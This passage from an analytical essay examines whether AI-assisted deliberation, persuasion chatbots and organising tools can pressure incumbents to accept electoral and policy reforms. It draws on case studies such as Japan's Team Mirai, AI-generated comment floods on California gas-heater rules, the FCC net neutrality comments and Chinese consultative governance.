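An incumbent who ignores a forum has little to fear from its participants, because they are too few to decide an election. Their agreement raises p, the added chance of losing office by blocking a reform, only if other voters hear about the agreement, care enough to change their vote and have another party they are willing to support.

The number of voters needed depends on how safe the incumbent's seat is. Suppose a legislator expects to win the next election by four percentage points, and forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points. The legislator's chance of losing is about 21%. If blocking a reform makes 1% of voters switch from the legislator to the main challenger, the lead falls to two points and the chance of losing rises to about 34%, so p is 0.13. For a colleague with a 20-point lead,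 the same switch leaves p close to zero. With L = 10 and V = 100, the first legislator would let the reform pass and the second would block it.

### Voters who weren't at the assembly

In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, some voters seem to have relied on the assembly when deciding how to vote. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2008), in *Deliberation, Information, and Trust*, analysed surveys from the campaign and found that people who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. Some knew little about the voting system but trusted the members because they were ordinary citizens. The link between knowing about the assembly and supporting its proposal is a correlation, and people who knew about it may have been more open to reform for other reasons.

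Evidence from Oregon is stronger because researchers could control who read a panel's advice. In 2010 the state began printing statements by panels of about two dozen citizens in the pamphlet it sends to voters before a referendum. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment in which reading one of these statements changed what people knew and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey gave more mixed results. The panel had voted 21 to 3 against the measure, which lengthened some prison sentences, but about 57% of voters approved it. A panel's statement can influence the people who read it but reach too few voters to change the result.

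Ireland's evidence is weaker on this point. *Scaling up Deliberation* (Suiter, Muradova and colleagues, 2020) reports an online experiment run shortly before the 2018 blasphemy referendum. Information from a citizens' panel improved people's knowledge and could make them more willing to consider the other side's view. These effects are good for public debate, but they don't threaten a politician unless they also change votes. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ on that year's abortion referendum, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The citizens' assembly may have had more influence on the politicians who decided to hold the referendum than on voters. Peixoto (2025), in *The Algorithmic Hand*, similarly credits the assembly with setting the agenda, and says its proposals gained political force only when the public ratified them.

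All these studies concern votes on a ballot question, which are a poor guide to p. A voter can support a reform in a referendum and still vote for the party that obstructs it. In May 2005, most of British Columbia's voters supported STV, but on the same day the province re-elected the government that had set the threshold STV failed to meet. The studies are better evidence about political cover, which depends on voters trusting the recommendation.

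### Whether people would trust a forum that uses AI

Using AI could weaken an assembly's value as a cue. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch studied 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI (summarised in Sharoff, 2026, *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*). If sceptics stay away, the forum will contain too many people who like technology, even if its members match the population in age and education. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking about attitudes to AI before they draw the lottery.

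As Sharoff points out, the Germans judged AI without seeing anything it had produced. British participants in the Habermas Machine experiments saw the AI's statements and preferred them to those of amateur mediators. Experience with AI may therefore make people more favourable to it. But voters outside a forum won't have that experience and will have to judge AI from a news report or an opponent's leaflet.

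Willingness to take part also differs from willingness to accept the result. Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to assess different ways of setting the EU budget. They tended to see decisions by an algorithm alone as illegitimate. When politicians decided with an algorithm's help, respondents rated the process and its results about as highly as existing arrangements, although they thought the existing arrangements gave citizens more of a say. AI-assisted deliberation is closer to politicians deciding with an algorithm's help, since people still make the decisions. Making that clear could help organisers persuade the public to accept the result.

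### Chatbots that change people's minds

AI could also reach people who never attend a forum, by discussing a reform with them individually. Controlled experiments suggest that these conversations can change opinions. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in an approaching election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were around ten points. The researchers also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This measure resembles a referendum on voting systems more closely than a candidate election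 does, because few people have a lifelong opinion about either subject.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom, across 707 political issues. The most persuasive version moved people's views by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among those who initially disagreed. Chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

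A reform's supporters and opponents could both use such a chatbot. If s is again the added chance of losing office by supporting a reform, an incumbent blocks it when L > (p − s)V, so only the difference between the two risks matters. With L = 10, V = 100, p = 0.15 and s = 0.02, the right-hand side is 13 and the incumbent lets the reform pass. If the supporters' chatbot raises p by 0.05 and the opponents' raises s by 0.05, the right-hand side stays at 13. If the opponents have more money and raise s by 0.05 while the supporters raise p by only 0.01, it falls to 9 and the incumbent blocks the reform.

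Defenders of the present rules may also have an easier task, because they don't have to agree on an alternative and voters confused by a new system will often vote against it. Effects will probably be smaller outside an experiment, because researchers recruited people for these conversations and most voters won't seek one out about electoral reform.

### Making it cheaper to organise

Peixoto, a visiting professor at the University of Southampton, thinks most work on AI and deliberation concentrates on the wrong problem. In the United States, universal background checks for gun buyers have broad support across party lines, but political action has stalled. More deliberation could confirm that people agree without making it any riskier for politicians to ignore them. Peixoto would therefore use AI to help people act on what they agree on, by making it easier for them to organise and riskier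 for politicians to ignore them. His argument concerns p in the blocking condition.

The paper describes three possible tools. One would search legislative calendars, news and lobbying records for the moments when pressure is most likely to work. It might estimate that 5,000 more calls by Wednesday would raise an amendment's chance of passing from 32% to 47%. Another would record what each supporter has contributed, so that people could see others doing their share. This addresses Olson's problem, since people are more willing to make an effort if they know others will too. A third would look for unlikely allies, such as food campaigners and environmentalists who both want to change farm subsidies.

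These tools are speculative, as Peixoto says, and none exists at scale. The figures for the amendment are only illustrative, and an accurate estimate would be hard to make because important votes are rare and each is different. Calls also influence legislators partly because they take effort. If software lets people make 5,000 calls with almost no effort, the legislator will learn less from them about how many people would change their vote. Mass AI-written comments already create a similar problem for public consultations.

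A more serious problem is that incumbents can use the same tools and have more money to spend on them. Peixoto expects incumbents to use them sooner and more effectively, and notes that the British government has adopted Parlex, a program that predicts how members of parliament will respond to a proposed policy. Peixoto also describes the telephone lines that American civil rights groups rented in the 1960s so that activists could report violence without going through hostile switchboard operators. The FBI tapped those lines. Peixoto wants movements to control the new tools they use. Public bodies may not be ready to supervise these tools either. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions lack the capacity to govern even AI-supported deliberation well.

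### The case for parties, unions and movements

Other critics doubt that better tools for forums are worth pursuing. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (2025), Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that citizens' assemblies invite people as individuals and leave out the parties, unions and movements that can keep a political conflict going. AI may increase the number of participants, but it doesn't connect them with those organisations, and participants who use the Habermas Machine don't argue with each other either.

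Their main example is a European Union panel on virtual worlds in 2023. The organisers gave members virtual-reality goggles so that they could meet as avatars, but held the online session almost entirely by ordinary video call. The panel's final recommendations were friendly to business and called for close cooperation with private firms. Oleart and Palomo Hernández observed the panel and concluded that it had neutralised political conflict. But without a comparison, we can't tell whether the format produced those recommendations or the members would have favoured them anyway.

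New Zealand's experience gives the critics some support, since party competition brought electoral reform there without a citizens' assembly. But an assembly doesn't have to replace other kinds of politics. In Ireland, a broad coalition of campaign groups took the abortion proposal to voters after the assembly made its recommendations.

Peixoto agrees with much of this, and writes that joining a random panel on segregation would have been the worst use of Rosa Parks's time. The two sides still disagree about whether software can strengthen organisations or only produce brief bursts of activity. Peixoto admits that a system that tells people when and where to act could leave them with no experience of organising and no lasting relationships. Lasting organisation matters a great deal for p, because a government that blocks a reform early in its term may not face voters for three or four years.

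### Legislators who learn what voters think

Politicians respond to their own estimate of p, so information about public opinion could change their votes even if the public does nothing. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

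In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) had less success with a website showing legislators their constituents' opinions on several issues. They repeatedly invited 2,346 legislators to use it, but only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate afterwards about their constituents' opinions. The New Mexico survey may have had more effect because it concerned an imminent decision.

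Both experiments used ordinary polls. A deliberative result is harder for a legislator to interpret, because it describes what people think after a discussion that most voters haven't had. In the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly, for example, a narrow majority came to favour easier entry for asylum seekers. A legislator who followed that majority would still face an electorate that probably disagreed. Deliberation might help the legislator find arguments that could win over more voters, but by itself it provides little information about p.

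Spending proposals also pose little threat to a legislator's seat. Better information could make legislators more confident in blocking an electoral reform if it showed that few constituents would change their vote over it.

### Team Mirai's seats and bills

If sitting legislators don't respond, reformers can try to elect others. Japan's Team Mirai is the most direct test of this approach so far. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, launched the party in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. In the lower house election of February 2026, the party won 3.97 million votes, or 6.9% of valid votes, according to Asia Times. It took 11 of the 465 seats, all through proportional representation.

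*Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes how the party gathers opinions. An AI interviewer questions voters about an issue, challenges their thinking and shows them how their views compare with the party's platform. People have spent about 8,000 hours talking to it. Before the election, another application collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions. After reviewing dozens of suggestions on the sales tax, the party decided to support keeping the current rate, although the large parties promised cuts, and proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead.

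This is closer to consultation than to deliberation, because voters talk to software, not to each other. Fewer than 1% of Team Mirai's voters can have asked a question, even if every question came from a different supporter. Sanders and Schneier, who are sympathetic and rely partly on what Anno told them, see digital democracy as the centre of the party's platform. But The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026) attributes the party's success to promoting government chatbots, self-driving buses and other new technology. The election result therefore shows that such a party can win seats, but not that voters supported it because of how it made its policies.

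In parliament, Team Mirai has worked with whichever parties share its aim on a bill. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that Team Mirai submitted a bill with the main opposition party and the Communists to investigate the effects of higher charges for expensive medical treatment. It also proposed a ban on political donations from companies and other organisations with Sanseito, another opposition party. The ban would be an institutional reform, like the Belgian panel's proposals on party funding.

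The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and its partner, the Japan Innovation Party, have proposed a milder bill on donations. As 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *企業・団体献金の3法案、衆院政治改革特別委に付託* ("Three bills on corporate and group donations sent to the lower house political reform committee"), the bill would leave the existing law unchanged and create a panel of experts in parliament, which would have until 30 September 2027 to reach a conclusion. Like Belgium's freeze on party grants, this lets the government respond to demands for reform while giving up little.

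Team Mirai had more influence over a law to create a second capital, a favourite project of the Japan Innovation Party. The ruling parties lacked a majority in the upper house, so they agreed to add a provision on information technology in return for Team Mirai's support. According to News On Japan's *Japan Enacts Law to Create Backup Capital in Major Disasters*, the bill passed by 123 votes to 121 in July 2026, so one supporter switching sides would have produced a tie. An opposition legislator from the Democratic Party for the People (DPFP) told Jiji Press that Team Mirai was playing into the ruling coalition's hands. But small parties normally trade their votes for parts of their programme. Team Mirai obtained a clause about technology, and the parties that agreed to it gave up no power.

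Its effect on other parties has been similar. Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the LDP had agreed to use two of Team Mirai's tools, one that explains bills to the public and one that tracks political money. Team Mirai also holds study meetings on AI for legislators from other parties. In July 2026 a cross-party study group on AI and democracy published its own proposals for modernising parliament, which still relies heavily on paper, telephone calls and fax. It is unclear whether Team Mirai influenced the proposals. Tools for explaining bills and tracking money may help voters hold parties to account, but a ruling party can accept them more easily than a ban on its donors.

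### An electoral reform that suits its sponsors

In late 2026 the LDP and the Japan Innovation Party, joined by the DPFP, tried to change the rules under which Team Mirai had won its seats. Their bill would abolish 31 of the 176 proportional seats in the lower house and none of the 289 single-member districts. If Team Mirai's seats fell in the same proportion, it would have about nine instead of 11. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc, DPFP agree to cut 31 lower house seats* (2026) quotes a Communist legislator who said that, by the LDP's own estimates, the ruling parties' combined share of seats would rise by several percentage points.

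The bill would also allocate the remaining proportional seats by a different formula, the modified Sainte-Laguë method, according to News On Japan's *Lower House Passes Bill to Cut 31 Proportional Representation Seats*. This method is usually more favorable to medium-sized and small parties than the one Japan uses now, so it might offset part of their losses. This may help explain why the DPFP, a medium-sized opposition party, supported the bill.

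All four experts who appeared before the lower house committee opposed the cut in seats, according to Xinhua's *Lower house passage of bill to cut seats draws criticism in Japan* (2026). In Jiji Press's *Japan Parties Voice Views on Lower House Seat Reduction* (2026), an opposition policy chief complained that majority parties should not change the electoral system for their own benefit. The lower house still passed the bill on 1 December, with Team Mirai voting against it.

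This fits Benoit's condition that electoral rules change when parties with enough votes expect to gain from the change. Team Mirai's nearly four million voters did not alter those expectations. In Adnkronos' *Team Mirai to Mull Joining Govt if Requested*, Anno acknowledged that the LDP had little reason to make concessions while it held more than two-thirds of the lower house. A majority of that size can also override the upper house, which reduces the value of Team Mirai's votes there. Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the party could triple its representation at the next elections. If the LDP believed this, it would have more reason to compete for Team Mirai's voters, but also to want fewer proportional seats.

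Jiji Press's *Lower House Passes Seat Cut Bill as Extension Eyed for Current Session* (2026) reported that the ruling parties might extend the parliamentary session beyond 12 December. The upper house had not yet voted on the bill, and opposition parties wanted to deal with a tax cut on food first. The bill's three sponsors together hold a majority in both houses, so they can pass it without Team Mirai.

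## How incumbents ignore, steer or flood the process

The sponsors of Japan's seat-cutting bill had enough votes to change the rules openly. Incumbents who lack the votes, or who want to avoid a public fight, can try to influence the consultation instead. If they succeed, the result is *capture*, meaning control of a process by the interests it should constrain. They can act at six points, from the choice of subject to the government's reply.

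| Countermove | What it costs the incumbent | How outsiders could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harmless topics | Almost nothing | Compare the agenda with petitions, polls and refused requests |
| Controlling who takes part | Some staff time, and a scandal if it comes out | Compare participants' opinions with those in a random survey |
| Owning or configuring the software | Little for whoever already runs the platform | Rerun the analysis from published votes and settings |
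| Shaping the summary | Very little, and it can happen by accident | Trace each claim back to what people wrote |
| Flooding the input | From cents to dollars per message, plus a risk of fines | Contact a random sample of senders and look for shared addresses |
| Ignoring the output | Whatever voters do about it, which is often nothing | Record what happened to each recommendation by a fixed date |

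None of these moves requires AI. But AI makes summaries and mass messages cheaper, and consultation software has settings that few people inspect.

### Safe subjects and friendly participants

President Macron opened France's Grand Débat in January 2019 with a letter that invited the public to discuss taxes but ruled out reversing his recent measures to encourage investment. Many Yellow Vest protesters wanted him to restore the wealth tax, and they could still ask for it, but he had already refused. An organiser who leaves a subject off the agenda doesn't have to refuse anything. The organiser may have a respectable reason for leaving it out, as when Taiwan's government kept vTaiwan mostly to digital questions. Outsiders can usually see which subjects are missing, but not why they were left out.

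Organisers also influence who takes part. Gelauff points out that the organisers of a Polis conversation effectively decide who hears about it by choosing advertisements and reminders. If a ministry announces a consultation mainly through trade associations, most responses will come from the trade, but the ministry can still truthfully say that anyone could have joined.

A lottery makes this harder, but it also needs checking. In 2018 the organisers of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly discovered that a recruiter for a polling company had signed up seven members through personal contacts instead of at random. The recruiter seems to have been cutting corners rather than serving a party. Someone with a political motive could have done the same, and comparing only the members' age and sex with the population's would not have revealed it.

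### Settings that few people see

Whoever runs the software can also control which statements participants see during the discussion. Gelauff could establish the moderation policy of 115 Polis conversations, and 59 of them used strict moderation, in which nobody sees a participant's statement until a moderator approves it. Polis doesn't notify participants of the moderator's decision on their statements, and the exported data don't explicitly record when a moderator approved or rejected a statement. Across the wider collection of 271 conversations, participants cast about 161,000 votes on other people's statements that moderators later removed, and the software left those votes out of its map of opinion.

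Moderators have good reasons to remove spam and duplicates. But an organiser could use the same power to remove an inconvenient proposal, and its author might assume it had attracted little interest.

Developers make some of the choices. Polis picks the next statement at random but favors statements that people have agreed with. After ten votes, a statement's estimated agreement is 11/12 if everyone agreed and 1/12 if everyone disagreed. Polis squares this estimate when weighting statements, so with everything else equal it is 121 times as likely to show the popular statement. After 30 unanimous votes on each, it is 961 times as likely. If the first people to see a proposed reform disagree with it, the reform may therefore never reach people who would like it.

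From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug disabled this weighting, so every statement had the same chance of appearing. The same proposal could therefore have appeared much more often in one conversation than in another held a year later or earlier, without either organiser intending it.

Gelauff doesn't accuse any organiser of manipulation, and could study these effects only because Polis is open source and many organisers publish their data. On a closed platform, outsiders would have nothing to check. Publishing the votes, the settings and the rejected statements takes little effort, so a government's refusal to do so would be a reason for suspicion.

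### What AI summaries leave out

An official who has a week to read 100,000 comments will mostly read a summary. American agencies already use AI to help process comments. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment.

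*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarise public opinion. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought most Americans would disagree with them. They scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in a minority, by about 0.02 on the AI question and up to 0.08 on tariffs.

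The gap of 0.08 is slightly larger than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was 0.07. The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, regardless of how their authors saw themselves. These scored 0.03 to 0.04 below the rest. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap almost disappeared, so group size alone did not explain it.

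The scores came from another AI model, which the researchers had trained on 3,600 human assessments. It agreed with people only moderately, although much more than general-purpose models did. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, and newer models may have narrowed it.

More recent evidence suggests that AI can also change the kind of argument an agency hears. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written feedback on proposed American regulations with public comments. It found that 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, against 16% of people's claims. Claims based on personal experience made up only 0.8% of what the models wrote. The researchers warn that a summariser with the same tendency would tell an agency what the "median lawyer" would have said. This is a plausible extension of the results rather than a finding, because the benchmark tested feedback more directly than summaries.

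These distortions can arise unintentionally, but an incumbent could also exploit them. A ministry that dislikes electoral reform could generate ten summaries of the same consultation and publish the one that makes reform look least popular, even though every sentence in it might be accurate. In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy), Noveck proposes standards that would make this harder, including links from each summary to the underlying evidence and a right for the people it represents to contest it. Organisers could also ask a random sample of participants whether they recognise their own opinion in the summary.

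### Twenty thousand comments on gas heaters

The best-documented recent case of flooding comes from Southern California. The comments concerned a policy reform and went to an open consultation that did not require participants to deliberate.

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed two rules to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales from 2027 and 90% by 2036. Manufacturers would have paid $100 for each gas furnace within the targets and $500 for each one above them. The fees for gas water heaters would have been $50 and $250. People could still have bought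 gas heaters. The district expected cleaner air to prevent almost 2,500 premature deaths and about 10,200 cases of asthma.

The board received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five in June 2025. A Los Angeles Times investigation, which appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, later traced the comments to CiviClick, a company in Washington that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Its chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region.

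District staff noticed that one email thanked the district's executive director for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that they also noticed several messages that came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

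Three out of five is weak evidence about the other 20,000. Even if the five had been a random sample, the share of people who knew nothing about their letters could have been anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They were not a random sample, since someone who finds a stranger's letter in their name may be keener to reply than someone who wrote one and forgot about it. A campaigner for the Sierra Club, a large environmental organisation that had supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four denied writing, according to *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a Fast Company article reposted by QOSHE.

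Nobody has established whether the campaign used AI, or how. CiviClick denies using AI to write these messages or sending any without consent. The company says its AI predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign and helps real people personalise their letters, for example with questions about how a tax rise would affect their budget. The district told Planning Magazine that it had not definitively concluded that AI generated the comments.

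It is also unclear who paid for the campaign, and Klink did not answer when asked. He is a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas, but that doesn't show that Sempra or its subsidiary paid for it.

### Other reasons the board may have voted no

Southern California Gas belonged to a coalition that persuaded officials in dozens of cities to oppose the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups, and a Democratic candidate for governor on his side. Shortly before the board voted, Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, threatened to sue the district if it passed penalties on gas appliances. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, some for the rules and some against them.

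Members who voted no also gave reasons that many voters would share. Janet Nguyen, an Orange County supervisor, objected that the rules would raise prices for ordinary households instead of targeting refineries or ports. Others worried about the electricity grid. Two of the seven would have had to vote yes for the rules to pass, and it is impossible to tell whether any two would have done so without the emails.

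Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". But consultants and software companies use such claims to sell their services. Opponents of the campaign also have a reason to stress its effect, because a defeat caused by forged letters is easier to reverse than one caused by the cost of a new furnace. The emails probably gave some hesitant members another reason to vote no. In terms of the blocking condition, they may have raised the members' estimate of s, the electoral risk of supporting the rules. But even if every letter was genuine, the senders made up only about one in 850 residents.

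After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to study weaker alternatives. By March 2026 it had set no date to consider them. That month 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the Los Angeles campaign, as reported in Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The request also covered a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that used another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle had found at least ten people who had not agreed to the messages in their names in that campaign. No formal investigation of the Los Angeles campaign had begun by mid-March, and nobody appears to have announced one since.

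### The net neutrality precedent

Forged comments became a political tool before language models could write convincing ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that about 18 million of the comments were fake.

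Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). That is about 49 cents per comment. The coalition hired companies called lead generators, which were supposed to offer people prizes such as gift cards for joining the campaign. Instead, they copied names and addresses they had already collected, and one used data that hackers had stolen and posted online, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021).

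The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs. Internal documents quoted in Fortune (2021) describe the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for a repeal he already favoured. The FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two that December. The comments probably didn't decide the outcome, since the chairman's party had a majority on the commission.

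Tech Newsday's *Three firms fined for fabricating comments on net neutrality* (2023) reports that the fake comments split about equally for and against net neutrality rules, and that a single college student submitted millions of them. So flooding doesn't require industry money, though that money helped one side hire others to do it.

Three of the lead generators agreed in 2023 to pay $615,000 in penalties over more than 2.4 million fake comments. That is about 26 cents per comment, around half the average price the broadband campaign had paid. A penalty that small, six years later, is a weak deterrent for a company with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

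Farrell and Schneier argued in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021) that investigators detected this fraud because it was relatively crude, and that AI would make the next one harder to spot. The 49-cent price supports their emphasis on detection. Fake messages were already cheap, so AI's main contribution may be to make each one different and believable.

Industry can also gain political cover without forging comments. When Louisiana wanted authority to license wells for storing carbon dioxide underground, some speakers at a federal hearing said they supported Energy Citizens, an oil industry campaign. A critic quoted in E&E News' *Inside the oil industry’s efforts to sway regulatory comment periods* said that regulators could point to such comments when local opposition appeared. The speakers were real people, so checking their identities would have found nothing wrong.

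### Why cheaper messages may help the firm more

Since everyone can use the same tools, cheaper messages might seem to help both sides equally. An illustrative example shows why they may not.

Suppose a reform would give a million people $10 each and cost one firm $5 million. Suppose also that 20,000 messages from either side would shift its chance of passing by ten percentage points. For the firm, a campaign of that size is worth 0.1 × $5 million = $500,000. If each message costs $30 to produce, the campaign costs $600,000 and the firm won't run it. If AI reduces the cost to $3 per message, the campaign costs $60,000 and the firm's expected gain is $440,000.

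The million beneficiaries have more at stake in total, because the same shift in their favour would be worth $1 million to them. But one person's message changes the reform's chance of passing by only 0.1/20,000, or 0.000005, so a sender who would gain $10 from the reform can expect a benefit of a two-hundredth of a cent. Even if software reduced the effort of writing to the equivalent of three cents, that would be 600 times the expected gain, so someone who cares only about the $10 would leave the writing to others.

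A campaign group could pay for the messages instead, and then the lower price would help the supporters. The campaign is worth an average of $1 to each of them. If each contributor gave $1, a $600,000 campaign would need money from 60% of the beneficiaries, while a $60,000 one would need only 6%. A cheaper campaign reduces Olson's problem but doesn't remove it, because each supporter would still do better if somebody else paid. The firm doesn't have this problem, because nobody else would pay for its campaign.

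People also write to regulators because they are angry or believe in a cause, so supporters of a rule usually comment too. The Los Angeles board received thousands of comments in favour of the heater rules, according to the Sierra Club's press release in CleanTechnica, *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney*. If each side in the example sent 20,000 messages, the effects would cancel out.

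Regulators may also learn to discount messages that take little effort to send, just as legislators may discount effortless phone calls. The firm and the million beneficiaries would then both lose a way of being heard, but the firm would still have its lobbyists and lawyers, while many of the beneficiaries would have no other way.

### What lotteries and identity checks can stop

An assembly chosen by lottery is much harder to flood, because sending more messages doesn't bring anyone more seats. Suppose that 1,000 of a million residents are loyal to the firm, and that half of them would accept an invitation, compared with 5% of everyone else. If the organisers invite 10,000 people at random, about five of the firm's supporters and 500 others will accept. An assembly of 100 drawn from these volunteers would contain about one supporter of the firm. Taiwan's online assembly on scam advertisements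 also began with a random draw, which gave it similar protection.

The firm could still try to influence the members after the draw. It might supply expert witnesses, advertise heavily during the assembly or pay for research that appears in the briefing materials. These methods are more expensive per person than email, but the firm has far fewer people to persuade. A lottery therefore also needs rules about evidence and contact with members.

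Open consultations can check identities instead. The Los Angeles air district is considering a secure portal that confirms each sender, which would have stopped anyone from using another resident's name without permission. Federal agencies are also considering ways to screen out AI-generated comments, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). But an agency can't learn from an identity check whether a real person wrote because of a misleading advertisement. Checks also deter some people with genuine opinions who don't want to give a government their personal details. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, suggests light checks such as asking for a postcode. This would keep it easy to comment, though anyone with a stolen mailing list would have the postcodes too.

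California passed a law on AI in public comment in September 2026. The text of *SB 1159* (2026) on GovBuddy forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. It also excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may take part in public comment, but lets people use AI for their own letters if they send about as many as an ordinary person would. Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, complaining that it makes participation harder without doing much about fraud, according to a California State Assembly legislative analysis. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban on AI impersonation would not have applied to the heater campaign, even if some senders had not consented.

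Consultation software can also resist coordinated groups to some extent. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, publishes a note when users who normally disagree find it helpful, and Polis uses a similar principle to find agreement. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that small coordinated groups could fake this kind of support for up to about a tenth of lower-quality notes. The researchers then developed a defence, which X adopted, that checks ratings against a random sample of the wider population, so random sampling helps even when a system is open to everyone.

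*Rules Before Oracles* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different design, which uses published rules to select arguments for a deliberative poll. In simulations, attackers who made up a quarter of participants lowered the design's completeness score from 0.815 to 0.759. Real attackers may use strategies that the simulations did not include. But few lobbying campaigns could recruit a quarter of the participants in a large consultation, so flooding need not ruin the process if its designers expect it.

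### Ignoring the result

An incumbent who fails to influence a consultation can still ignore it, and this is usually the easiest option. Dropping a recommendation that few voters have heard of carries almost no political risk, as with Taiwan's alcohol bill. A public promise to respond makes the recommendation harder to ignore, and the law can make it harder still.

Outright refusal is easy to see, so governments have reason to prefer less visible forms, such as welcoming a report and then sending it to a committee. Because the committee may be doing useful work, an observer can't infer bad faith from one delay. A public register listing every recommendation, the official responsible and the date of a decision would at least show a pattern over time.

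Being ignored also affects whether people take part again. Noveck warns that consultation without action becomes "performative listening" and makes people more cynical. This may help an incumbent, because if citizens stop attending, the next consultation will attract mostly organised interests, and the government can cite the low turnout as evidence that the public doesn't care about the subject.

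### Consultation that strengthens a government in China

Some governments follow the advice they receive and become harder to challenge as a result. In *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011), Baogang He and Mark Warren argue that China's government uses public discussion to solve governing problems without giving citizens the power to replace their rulers. They think this could lead to more democracy, but could also make the existing system more stable.

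One of the best-known examples is Zeguo, a township in eastern China. In 2005 its leaders asked a random sample of residents to take part in a Deliberative Poll about 30 possible building projects, only some of which the township could afford. The poll did not cover who should lead the township. Participants gave high priority to sewage treatment, and the local legislature adopted their main choices. The township's Communist Party secretary said the leadership had gained power by giving up some of the final say, because people saw its decisions as more legitimate.

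Chinese officials also seem to respond more when ignoring people is risky. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare benefits to more than 2,000 county governments. About a third replied to a plain request. The share rose by eight to ten percentage points when the message mentioned collective protest or a complaint to higher officials. This resembles the effect of p in the blocking condition, except that the danger comes from superiors and unrest instead of elections.

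The Chinese government also floods online discussion. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in a 2017 study that people working for the government fabricate about 448 million social media posts a year. Most of the posts they examined changed the subject, often by praising the country, rather than arguing with critics. Their earlier research found that censors tolerated much criticism of officials but removed posts that might lead to collective action. The government could thus learn what people disliked while making it harder for them to organise.

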